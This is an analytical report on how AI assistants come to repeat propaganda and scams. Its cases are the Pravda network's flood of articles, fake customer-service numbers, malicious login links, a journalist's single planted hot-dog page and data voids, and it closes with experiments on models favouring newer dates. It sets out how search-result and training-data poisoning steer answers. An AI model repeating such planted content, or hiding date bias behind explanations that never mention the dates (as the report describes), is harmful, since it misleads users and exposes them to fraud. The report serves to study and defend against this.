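The estimate of 3.6 million articles a year depends heavily on which ten sites the researchers picked, because the Serbian-language site accounted for over half the articles in the sample. Without that site, the same method gives about 2 million. Including the US site, which was outside the sample but published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, raises the estimate to about 9 million. The researchers thought 3.6 million was probably too low. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks disinformation, later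 put the output at up to 23,000 articles a day, or more than 8 million a year.

Even 2 million articles a year is about 5,500 a day, nearly 4,000 times the 1.4 a day needed for one question in the model. But many of these articles are translations or copies of one another, so the network covers far fewer subjects than one would expect from the totals.

The American Sunlight Project argued that the network may exist to influence language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Its main evidence was that the sites seem badly designed for human readers, because they have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. They also get very few visitors. According to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT. Telegram channels linked to the network averaged 43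 followers. An operator who keeps publishing thousands of articles a day for almost no readers may instead be aiming them at search engines and AI crawlers.

This evidence about motive is indirect. The American Sunlight Project also considered that the operators may simply want to saturate the web, or may hope people will believe a claim they see in several places. The poor design could simply result from cheap automation. NewsGuard also cites John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different operation, and the quotation doesn't show what Pravda's operators intended. Their motive matters less than whether the network's pages change answers.

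### What the NewsGuard audit found

The main evidence that they do comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten leading chatbots about each one in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, a "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. This gave 450 answers:

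| Result | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 151 |
| Refuted it | 48.22% | 217 |
| Gave no useful answer | 18.22% | 82 |

All ten chatbots repeated at least some of the claims. Eight cited sources, and seven of those cited Pravda articles. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, six chatbots repeated the claim as fact. There was no ban, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. One chatbot supported its answer with three articles from the network's Trump-themed site.

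The strongest evidence for the flooding view is that the assistants repeatedly cited these sites, even though the sites had almost no readers and NewsGuard gave them a trust score of 7.5 out of 100. It seems unlikely that the assistants chose them for their popularity or reputation. A plausible explanation is that the sites supplied a large number of recent, on-topic pages.

The 33% rate is weaker evidence than it appears. A third of the prompts tried to produce misinformation and another third took the claim as given, so the combined rate doesn't represent ordinary use. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning. Still, some neutral questions produced false answers. When asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots said yes and cited Pravda articles, but the story came from a staged video.

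The source of a repeated claim is also hard to trace. The network copies everything it publishes, so a chatbot may have found the claim in the original Russian source. It may also have accepted what the prompt said. The firmest figure is the 56 answers, 12% of the total, that linked to Pravda articles containing the false claims. But this is not the number of answers the network changed, because some of the 56 refuted the claim and still listed Pravda as a source.

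An earlier NewsGuard audit raises further doubt about the role of volume. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ten leading chatbots repeated claims from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, 31.75% of the time in July 2024. That operation relied on fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times" and, by NewsGuard's account, on fabricated whistleblower videos. The two operations were quite different, yet chatbots repeated their claims at nearly the same rate, though the comparison is rough because the audits used different claims. Academic critics later argued that a lack of reliable coverage explains the Pravda results better than flooding does.

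NewsGuard also overstated the scale when it wrote that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The American Sunlight Project extrapolated that figure from a few days in early 2025, not from a count of articles from 2024. In NewsGuard's audit, the chatbots cited 92 different articles.

Most importantly, nobody varied the date or the number of Pravda's pages. The pages were new and numerous, and they often dealt with claims that few reliable outlets had covered. Viginum also found that the operators used search engine optimisation, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on Wikipedia to the network's sites. Any of these factors could explain why the assistants cited the pages.

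### Live search or training data

Many accounts of the network don't distinguish pages that an assistant finds by searching from pages that a model was trained on. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the same audit as evidence about training data. NewsGuard added to the confusion by also explaining how propaganda in training data could change a model.

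The difference matters because a preference for new pages affects only retrieval. Training a model on an archive of web pages doesn't give newer pages more weight. Evidence that the network's pages have entered training data therefore doesn't show that this preference makes assistants easier to manipulate.

The 56 answers with links are evidence that the chatbots were retrieving pages live. The answer about the Azov video is especially strong evidence because it cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit in early March. No developer could have trained and released a model on that article in two weeks. The example also shows that a new page from a little-read site can reach an assistant's answers within days. It doesn't show that a recency prior was responsible, because the claim was new and there were no older pages about it to displace.

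The warning about LLM grooming mainly concerns training. The American Sunlight Project said in its press release that the network's content was probably flooding the training data of language models. Researchers at DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, searched for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

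Developers filter the archive before using it, so a page in it may never reach a model. The researchers tested for memorisation by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. They could not test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

They did test other propaganda. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of its articles in the tests. In these two cases, the total number of pages was a poor guide to what the model had memorised.

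DFRLab nevertheless concluded that the Pravda pages in Common Crawl would "almost certainly skew future LLM responses". That prediction is too confident given DFRLab's own result for Reliable Russian News. The pages could still influence models through training, but the case that flooding sways live search answers doesn't depend on it.

### Fake support lines and login pages

Criminals have a simpler aim than propagandists. They only need an assistant to give out one wrong telephone number or link, not to repeat a particular view of the war in Ukraine.

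In September 2026, Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described such campaigns in research called "Dark Sourcery". According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the scammers post fake customer-service numbers for well-known companies where AI assistants will find them. A person who asks an assistant how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the airline does. The researchers detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase.

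Thousands of new posts appear every day, which looks like flooding. Lasker also pointed to repetition, saying that people fully trust a number when an AI engine gives it as fact and several sources back it up. But the posts appear on government and university websites and on social media, so the scammers may be benefiting from those sites' reputations. Aurascape, a security company, had earlier found fake airline numbers on compromised government and university sites.

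Archived copies of a fake post can keep supplying the number to AI systems after a site removes the original, which counts against newness as the main cause. If newness were essential, these copies should lose influence as they age, unless a system treats them as new pages. The researchers did not report a test that separated the effects of newness, the number of pages and the host site.

The companies' replies show how hard it is to establish even the basic facts. Google told the researchers that its programme for rewarding reports of security flaws did not cover misleading AI answers. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", because answers vary from one query to the next. Chen and Koudas's repeated runs also showed this variation. But a fake number that appears in one answer out of fifty can still reach many people, even though a single attempt to reproduce it will usually fail.

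Measuring the risk takes many queries. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports tests from June 2026 in which the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of major banks and retailers. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7%, or about 49, contained a malicious link. Perplexity returned the most such answers. One Copilot answer listed a fake Wells Fargo login page as its first link. In another case, an AI search recommended a fake shop to someone who had asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

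Companies want their official login pages to be easy to find, so these questions have good answers available. The fake pages got in anyway, which supports the flooding view and is hard to explain by missing coverage alone. Yet the official pages had not disappeared. The answers averaged about seven links, and only 0.28% of all the links were malicious. A typical bad answer therefore had one dangerous link among several harmless ones, which doesn't look like the model's outcome, where ten new pages take all ten places.

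Netcraft blames the need to judge new sources quickly and with little information. This is plausible, since phishing sites are often short-lived and many of these were probably new. But Netcraft did not report how old the malicious pages were, compare them with older copies, or count how many pages each scammer had published. Its example of how easily somebody can fool an assistant involves a single page rather than a flood. In February 2026 a technology journalist used a page on his own website to get several AI search tools to name him the best hot-dog eater in his profession.

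## The case that missing coverage is the real weakness

Nobody else had written about which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, so an assistant that searched for the answer would find his page or nothing. Some researchers think successful manipulation usually relies on this kind of gap in coverage.

### Searches with little to find

The idea comes from research on search engines. In 2018 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, coined the term "data void" for searches that turn up few or no results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first pages were mostly entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd thought anyone could get a website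 onto that first page with some new content and basic search engine optimisation. Few people would look further, since less than 3% of Bing queries led to the second page.

Most voids do no harm until something makes many people search for the same term. In an expanded edition of the report in 2019, Golebiewski and boyd listed five types:

| Type | How the void arises |
|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name or place before reliable outlets have written about it |
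| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish material around it, then push it into wider use |
| Outdated terms | Writers drop a term while people are still searching for it |
| Fragmented concepts | Manipulators separate related ideas, so that people with different politics find different material |
| Problematic queries | A disturbing search keeps returning bad results because nobody publishes anything better |

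The age of pages matters most for breaking news and outdated terms. Just after a news event, no old pages about it exist. The only new pages about an outdated term come from people who have a reason to keep writing about it.

### Breaking news and forgotten terms

Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before November 2017, when a gunman killed at least 26 people there. As people turned to search engines for news, a network of political activists tried to link the attack to antifa, a loose collection of anti-fascist groups. They posted on Twitter and Reddit because they knew search engines promote posts from those sites when little else is available. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), they also used fake accounts to feed journalists misleading questions and hints.

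Gizmodo's *Once Again, Google Promoted Disinformation and Propaganda After a Mass Shooting* reported that a Google search for the gunman's name that evening returned posts from a conspiracy theorist and unfounded claims that he belonged to antifa. Newsweek then covered the rumour under the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media", but search engines cut off "According to Far-Right Media". About 48 hours after the shooting, VICE reported that articles from more reputable outlets had pushed many of the false links down the results.

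A recency prior would have made little difference to this contest. At Grofsky's default settings, a post written six hours before a news report would have lost only 0.004 of its 0.30 bonus. The manipulators benefited from publishing before reliable coverage existed, and their advantage shrank as news reports appeared.

The preference for new pages does much more damage with outdated terms. Golebiewski and boyd blame the void around such terms partly on search engines' "dependence on freshness", and the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) notes in its summary of their report that manipulators can exploit it for a long time. A formula like Grofsky's can in effect create this void even when plenty of good pages about the term exist, because it can rank a mediocre new page above all of them if reputable writers have published nothing on the subject for two months.

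Under the same formula, this void appears easy to repair. An updated version of an excellent old page, with a similarity of 0.90 to the question, would stay ahead of brand-new pages at 0.60 for about 24 days and brand-new pages at 0.75 for about nine. One careful publisher could therefore hold first place by publishing an update every week or every few weeks, although hostile pages could still take the places below. A search operator could also reduce the recency bonus for forgotten terms. Golebiewski and boyd likewise thought that search engines could deal with these terms much more easily than with breaking news or newly coined phrases.

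### Testing the idea on the Pravda network

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked whether data voids could explain why chatbots cite the Pravda network. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions in English to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran four instances of each chatbot from Manchester and four from Bern to allow for random variation, which gave 416 answers in total.

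Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" The last five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

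Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 cast doubt on the claim, but ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified Pravda as a source of disinformation.

All 34 citations came from five combinations of question and chatbot:

| Subject of the question | Chatbot | Answers citing Pravda, out of 8 |
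|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian defence official stealing $46 million | Copilot | 8 |
| US biological weapons laboratories in Armenia | Copilot | 8 |
| NATO facilities and officers in Odesa | Copilot | 8 |
| Azov fighters burning an effigy of Trump | Grok-2 | 6 |
| The Pentagon supervising 13 laboratories in Armenia | Copilot | 4 |

The 8% average is misleading because Copilot cited Pravda every time on three questions and never on nine others, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. No chatbot linked to Pravda when asked about the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find better sources, and that successful "grooming" would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

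The pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but 13 questions are very few. If the five questions that led to Pravda links had been chosen at random from the 13, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of them concerned the three widely debunked claims. The researchers' statistical test gives a stronger result, but it counts each of the 416 answers as a separate observation, even though many are answers to the same question.

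The researchers also didn't count how many reliable pages existed for each question. They inferred a lack of coverage from how narrow the question was. But they had modelled the narrow questions on Pravda's own stories, so Pravda's pages would have matched them closely even if good coverage had existed. Either close wording or missing coverage could therefore explain the citations.

The evidence against newness as the explanation is somewhat better. The two Pravda stories that the researchers cite as models for their questions appeared five and ten weeks before the test. If the recency bonus had a half-life of 14 days, the stories would have kept at most about a sixth of it. But the chatbots may have cited other, newer Pravda pages.

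Voids explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and cited Pravda in none of them. It may have found the claims on other sites or made a mistake without any source. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out hallucination, in which a model invents information. They think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors and none invented web addresses.

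### Why NewsGuard got a different result

NewsGuard had reported a much higher rate of false answers only weeks earlier:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material tested | 15 false claims | 13 questions |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

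The two audits found very different rates of false answers but similar rates of links to Pravda. Excluding the three widely debunked claims raises the share of answers citing Pravda in the later audit from 8% to 11%, close to NewsGuard's 12%. The chatbots therefore retrieved the network's pages about as often in both audits, and the results differ mainly in what the chatbots did with those pages.

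NewsGuard's leading and malign prompts, and its decision to count answers that repeated a claim with a warning, explain some of the gap. NewsGuard also tested only claims that the network had spread, with no comparison group of famous claims. The critics also complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, which makes it impossible to work out how much each difference contributed.

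Timing may have affected the results too. When Alyukov and colleagues asked in April about the Truth Social story, which six of the chatbots NewsGuard tested had repeated, none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. By then, NewsGuard's report and the press coverage that followed had given search engines new pages debunking the story, so the audit itself may have supplied the missing coverage. The companies may also have corrected their chatbots' answers about that one story.

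Alyukov and colleagues call their audit preliminary and warn against generalising from it. In a small extra test from the UK, 10% of Grok-3's answers supported false claims and none of Grok-2's did, so results for one model may not hold for the next. All of these models are now well over a year old. The audit also used only English. Golebiewski and boyd expected voids to be worse in other languages, where there is less material, and the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages. An English-only test may therefore miss the places where the network is most effective.

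A campaign can depend on both "grooming" and voids, although the audit's title contrasts them. A void leads to a false answer only if somebody publishes something false in it. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids deliberately, because a network doing so would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything will also cover many obscure subjects. Volume could then matter because it puts one page in each of thousands of voids, even if a second page in any of them adds little.

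Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank whose Israeli-funded website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. By the same reasoning, if missing coverage is the main weakness, those reports should barely affect answers to general questions about Israel, which news outlets cover constantly. They could still supply the answer to a narrow question that no newspaper has addressed.

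### One page about hot dogs

The hot-dog test shows the simplest kind of void. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, had heard that a single article on your own website could change what AI tools tell people. In February 2026 he wrote one called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his claims within 24 hours, although his site gets little traffic.

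Claude did not repeat the claims on Germain's page. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Gizmodo also found that Google's search data for the subject was a flat line, so almost nobody had been looking for the answer Germain supplied.

Germain's test shows that one page on an obscure site can be enough to manipulate an assistant when no other page covers the subject. It provides little evidence about volume, because Germain didn't publish more copies to measure their effect. It also doesn't show whether the page's newness helped, because an assistant that ignored dates would still have ranked the only page on the subject first.

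After seeing Germain's story, Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, published a page that ranked her first, citing a later contest in Paris. The AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain even though her page was newer, so newness alone didn't decide the answer. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages now mentioned his title, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. This was only one attempt, and Germain couldn't remember whether the tool was Google's or ChatGPT.

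Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo soon found that their AI tools had stopped presenting him as champion. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, now reported no known prominent tech journalists in competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of other journalists, and when Gizmodo pressed for real information, its reply described Germain's claim as misleading or humorous.

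Any correction may have applied only to the hot dog claims. Germain had also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's summary described two of them by name.

In May 2026 Google changed its spam policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. The definition had not mentioned AI before, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced, Ticong (2026) reported in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. One rule prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. That rule fits mass publishing better than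 Germain's single page, which only the general definition of spam would cover.

The policy also applies only to Google. Twelve days after the change, Germain said on the On Point episode *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that Google's AI search was still "surprisingly easy to manipulate".

### Voids that people make

A manipulator can create a new void by coining a term, so reliable publishers can't solve the problem just by filling the important gaps that already exist. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, members of conspiracy forums used the phrase "crisis actors" for survivors and parents. The phrase reached national news six years later, after another school shooting, when a CNN interviewer asked a student about it so that he could deny it. People who then searched for the phrase found material that conspiracy theorists had been building up for years.

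Those pages ranked well partly because they had been online so long. A strong preference for new pages might even have helped here, by raising the first articles that debunked the phrase. Such a preference can therefore make a void worse or better, depending on whether the manipulative pages or the accurate ones are newer.

Coining a term gives a page little competition at first, but it doesn't determine which page ranks highest once others arrive. In 2004 a search optimisation company held a contest to reach the top of Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. Specialists published large numbers of pages about it. Anil Dash, a blogger, won by writing a single post and asking his readers to link to it. Nieman Lab reported that the post was still first in 2019. It ranked first because of links and the reputation of Dash's blog, not the number or newness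 of pages, which supports the view that placement matters most.

AI assistants could also run into voids that their users never see, because the assistants rewrite a question into several narrower searches. A well-covered question may produce one search on a detail that only a hostile site has written about. In other cases the rewriting could help by replacing a manipulator's phrase with ordinary words that lead to better pages. The tests of Copilot and Grok-2 can't separate these effects, because Alyukov and colleagues recorded the answers but not the searches behind them.

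The theory also becomes impossible to disprove if researchers call a question a void only after an assistant has answered it badly. Germain found AI tools taking their answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey from promotional press releases. Many pages cover that subject, although independent ones may be rare. The bank login pages in Netcraft's tests don't fit the theory easily either. Researchers need to measure coverage before they judge the answers. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) took a step towards this in *Filling the Data Void* by charting Google searches, news coverage and Wikipedia edits over time, which can show when public interest grows faster than the supply of reliable material.

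If missing coverage is the weakness, the remedy is to publish something better. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages achieves little if nothing good replaces them. They also describe how this remedy can fail. The white supremacist who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that a search for "black on white crime" had helped to radicalise him. After news coverage of the murders brought other material into the results for that phrase, white nationalists moved to a different one.

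Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, and should pass warnings about thin results to the chatbots that use them. An assistant could then tell the user that it has found no reliable source, much as Google eventually did about hot dogs. This should work best when a search returns almost nothing. It is harder with an outdated term, because a steady supply of fresh hostile pages can make the subject appear well covered if the system only counts pages.

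## Whether AI systems prefer a page because it is new

A steady supply of new pages helps a manipulator more if AI systems prefer pages because they are new. Only the flooding view relies on this assumption. Researchers can test it by changing only the date on a text. Most evidence from deployed products is weaker because it comes from marketing firms that measured the age of cited pages, and old and new pages differ in much more than their dates.

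### Invented dates on search results

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known laboratory test in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, using 53 queries from TREC's 2021 passage-ranking evaluation and 76 from the 2022 one. For each query, a keyword search retrieved 100 passages and a language model reranked them. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage. The dates were one year apart, from January 1, 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest. The same model then reranked the dated list.

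The table shows how much the order changed. Where a cell gives a range, it covers the two sets of queries.

| Model | Average move, in places | Rise in the top ten's average year | Largest single move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6–3.8 | 3.0–3.2 | 95 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1–2.3 | 1.3–1.9 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8–2.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0–5.3 | 3.9–4.8 | 93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4–2.6 | 2.2–2.8 | 83 |
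| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.5–3.7 | 2.0–2.8 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.9–2.3 | 0.8–1.5 | 87 |

In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the model to choose again. On average, Llama 3 8B reversed 25% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 21%, Qwen 2.5 7B 12% and Qwen 2.5 72B 9%.

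Fang and colleagues concluded that every model they tested favours new content, and that larger models generally do so less.

### Why the experiment overstates its case

Even taken at face value, the effect on the rankings is small. If dates had completely overridden relevance, the list would have been reversed, and the average year of the top ten would have risen by 90 years, from 1930.5 to 2020.5. The largest actual rise was 4.8 years, about 5% of that.

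The rise may not measure a preference for newness. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that entered was newer than the one it replaced, and the average year could only stay the same or go up. If a model ignored the dates and replaced the tenth passage with one picked at random from the lower 90, the average year would rise by about 4.6 years, nearly as much as the largest rise in the experiment. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the top ten began with the lowest possible average, yet they treat any rise as evidence that the model favours newer passages.

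They also describe a "seesaw", in which the top of the list got newer, the bottom got older and the middle hardly changed. Reshuffling the list without regard to dates would produce the same pattern, because passages near the top can mostly be replaced only by newer ones from lower down, and passages near the bottom only by older ones from higher up.

Some reshuffling was likely even without dates. The first reranking started from the keyword search's order, and the second started from the order the model had produced in the first. The models read ten passages at a time in overlapping groups, so a different starting order changes which passages they compare. Fang and colleagues report no control run that repeated the second reranking without dates, gave every passage the same date or assigned the dates at random. Without such a control, it is impossible to tell how much of the reshuffling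 the dates caused.

The test with pairs avoids the problem of the starting order but has its own bias. The new date always went to the passage the model had just rejected, so every reversal counted as a preference for newness. Some of the original choices must have been close, and any extra line of text might have tipped them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of GEO research, cites an audit of AI search in which repeating the same run changed 9 to 28% of decisions, even at the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. That audit covered different systems, so its figures can't serve as a baseline for these models, but they show why the experiment needed one.

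All four models reversed their choices least often when both passages were irrelevant. Llama 3 70B reversed 11% of those choices, compared with 30% of its choices between highly relevant passages. Dates may matter more when both passages answer the question, or those pairs may have been harder to tell apart.

### Tests that swap the dates

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used the control that Fang's experiment lacked. They asked six models to pick the better of two texts, one labelled as new (2025) and the other as old (1950). They then swapped the labels and asked again. A model that ignores the labels should pick the first text equally often both times, and random variation in its choices should cancel out.

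On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first text 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled as new. Preferring newer text can be sensible for such questions, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. It makes much less sense for creative writing, yet the labels still shifted the choices on 100 pairs of stories by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 for GPT-4o and 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. The models rarely mentioned the dates when explaining which story they chose, so an engineer who reads such explanations would probably miss the bias.

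This is better evidence that dates can affect a model's judgment, but the models were judging answers, not ranking web pages, and several are about as old as Fang's. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) tested conditions closer to those of a current assistant. Its six models included three from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. The researchers gave each model two product reviews, presented as web search results, and recorded which one it cited first. The reviews differed in only one respect, and the researchers showed them in both orders. They also replaced brand names with invented ones, so that familiarity with a company couldn't affect the result.

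For each comparison of dates they used 80 pairs of reviews, and each model answered 2,400 times. The table gives the estimated odds that a model cited the first kind of page before the second:

| Comparison | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Dated 2026 against dated 2019 | 14 to 1 | Over 10,000 to 1 |
| Dated 2026 against no date | 1.15 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| No date against dated 2019 | 1.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

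All six models clearly preferred a 2026 date to a 2019 one. The other two comparisons, a 2026 date against no date and no date against a 2019 one, each gave statistically reliable results in only two or three models. This would be odd if models simply gave each page a bonus for being new. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a recent date beat no date by about 2 to 1, and no date beat an old one by 2.3 to 1. With a simple bonus, a recent date would then beat an old one by between 4 and 5 to 1, but the estimate was over 10,000 to 1. That estimate is unreliable because it comes from nearly unanimous choices, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The models seem to compare dates when both pages show one, and a date seems to have much less effect when the other page has none.

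A new date would then help a page mainly against competing pages that show older dates. This could hurt honest publishers who date their pages clearly, but would do little harm to old pages with no visible date.

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested only product reviews, and a review from 2019 is a poor guide to what to buy in 2026. According to the survey of GEO research, a recent date should help with time-sensitive questions but not necessarily with stable definitions. The two reviews were also equally good, so the date served only as a tiebreaker. A flood of mediocre pages can succeed only if newness outweighs quality, as it does in Grofsky's fused score. None of these experiments measured how large a difference in quality a newer date can outweigh in a language model.

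In a collection-date test by Oh and colleagues, models tended to favour the version of a page whose date matched the one in the question, even though the other version was dated a day later. The models were reacting to how close a page's date was to the question's, not simply to how new the page was. For an ordinary question about the present, the newest date is also the closest, so either preference would lead to the same choice.

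The same work suggests that results from older models may not hold for current ones. Letting Qwen 3.5 reason before answering cut its loss of accuracy from 30 points to 11. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 hardly reacted on the Wikipedia pages. When set to high reasoning effort, they also correctly answered every question about invented records, whichever way the dates were assigned. But this experiment tested which of two versions a model believed, not how it ranks new pages against old ones, and a company may well use a smaller and cheaper model for ranking.

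### How old the cited pages are

The most widely quoted figure for deployed products comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. In *New Study*, Law (2025) compared the ages of nearly 17 million pages cited by AI products or listed in Google's ordinary results. Pages cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini were 1,064 days old on average, 25.7% less than the 1,432-day average for Google's results.

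The comparison has three problems. Law's own table gives 1,416 days for Google's results, which lowers the difference to 24.9%. The AI average leaves out Google's AI Overviews, which cited pages 16 days older than the ordinary results. For the pages ChatGPT cited, the average time since publication was 958 days, but the average time since the last update was 989 days. A page can't be updated before it is published, so the two averages must come from different pages or include wrong dates.

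Even if the 25.7% is roughly right, the average page the assistants cited was nearly three years old. A recency prior with a half-life of 14 days would give a page that old almost no bonus. Assistants either don't apply such a prior to most questions or give other factors more weight.

*Study* (2026), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited between March and June 2026 in answers relevant to four companies: a pet retailer, a holiday rental site, an energy supplier and a bank. Of the 7,683 pages with a readable update date, 75% had been updated within the past year. Of the 4,124 that also had a readable publication date, 72% had been updated within the past year, but only 42% were first published in that time.

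Many of the apparently fresh pages were therefore old pages that somebody had edited, which doesn't look like mass publishing. Pages cited in all four months were also less likely to have been updated within a year (68%) than pages cited in only one (86%). Seer Interactive concludes that assistants favour recently updated pages, but it didn't check how many comparable uncited pages had also been updated within a year. If 75% of those had been, updating would have made no difference.

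A third firm, Search Atlas, compared citations with web search on and off. Bhan (2025), in *URL Freshness in LLM-Generated Answers*, found that most datable pages cited with search on were less than about 300 days old. But Bhan could date only 10,329 of 90,000 citations (11%), and pages that publish a machine-readable date may well be newer than the rest. With search off, OpenAI's model still cited mostly recent pages, with ages peaking at under 500 days. No live ranking could have caused this, so citations can skew towards recent pages even when the search doesn't favour them.

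The three firms can't agree on which assistant cites the newest pages:

| Source | Newest pages | Oldest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Law | ChatGPT | Perplexity, apart from AI Overviews |
| Bhan | Gemini | OpenAI |
| Seer Interactive | Gemini | Perplexity |

The products changed between these studies, so each result may be right for the date and questions it covers. But all three firms sell services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, and advice to keep updating pages is good for that business.

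### What else makes cited pages look new

The questions matter a great deal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, dealt with this by putting the same questions to Google and three AI products, 100 about consumer electronics and 100 about cars. All the questions asked for rankings. The table gives the median age of the pages, with the share that the researchers could date in brackets:

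| System | Electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days (93%) | 148 days (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 80 days (93%) | 162 days (73%) |
| Perplexity | 90 days (63%) | 217 days (43%) |
| Google | 130 days (62%) | 493 days (44%) |

The AI products cited newer pages than Google returned for both cars and electronics, so a different mix of questions can't explain the whole gap. But the subject mattered as much as the system. Claude, which cited the newest pages, still cited older pages about cars than Google returned about electronics. A firm that asks an assistant more questions about phones and a search engine more questions about cars would seem to find a strong preference for new pages that neither system has.

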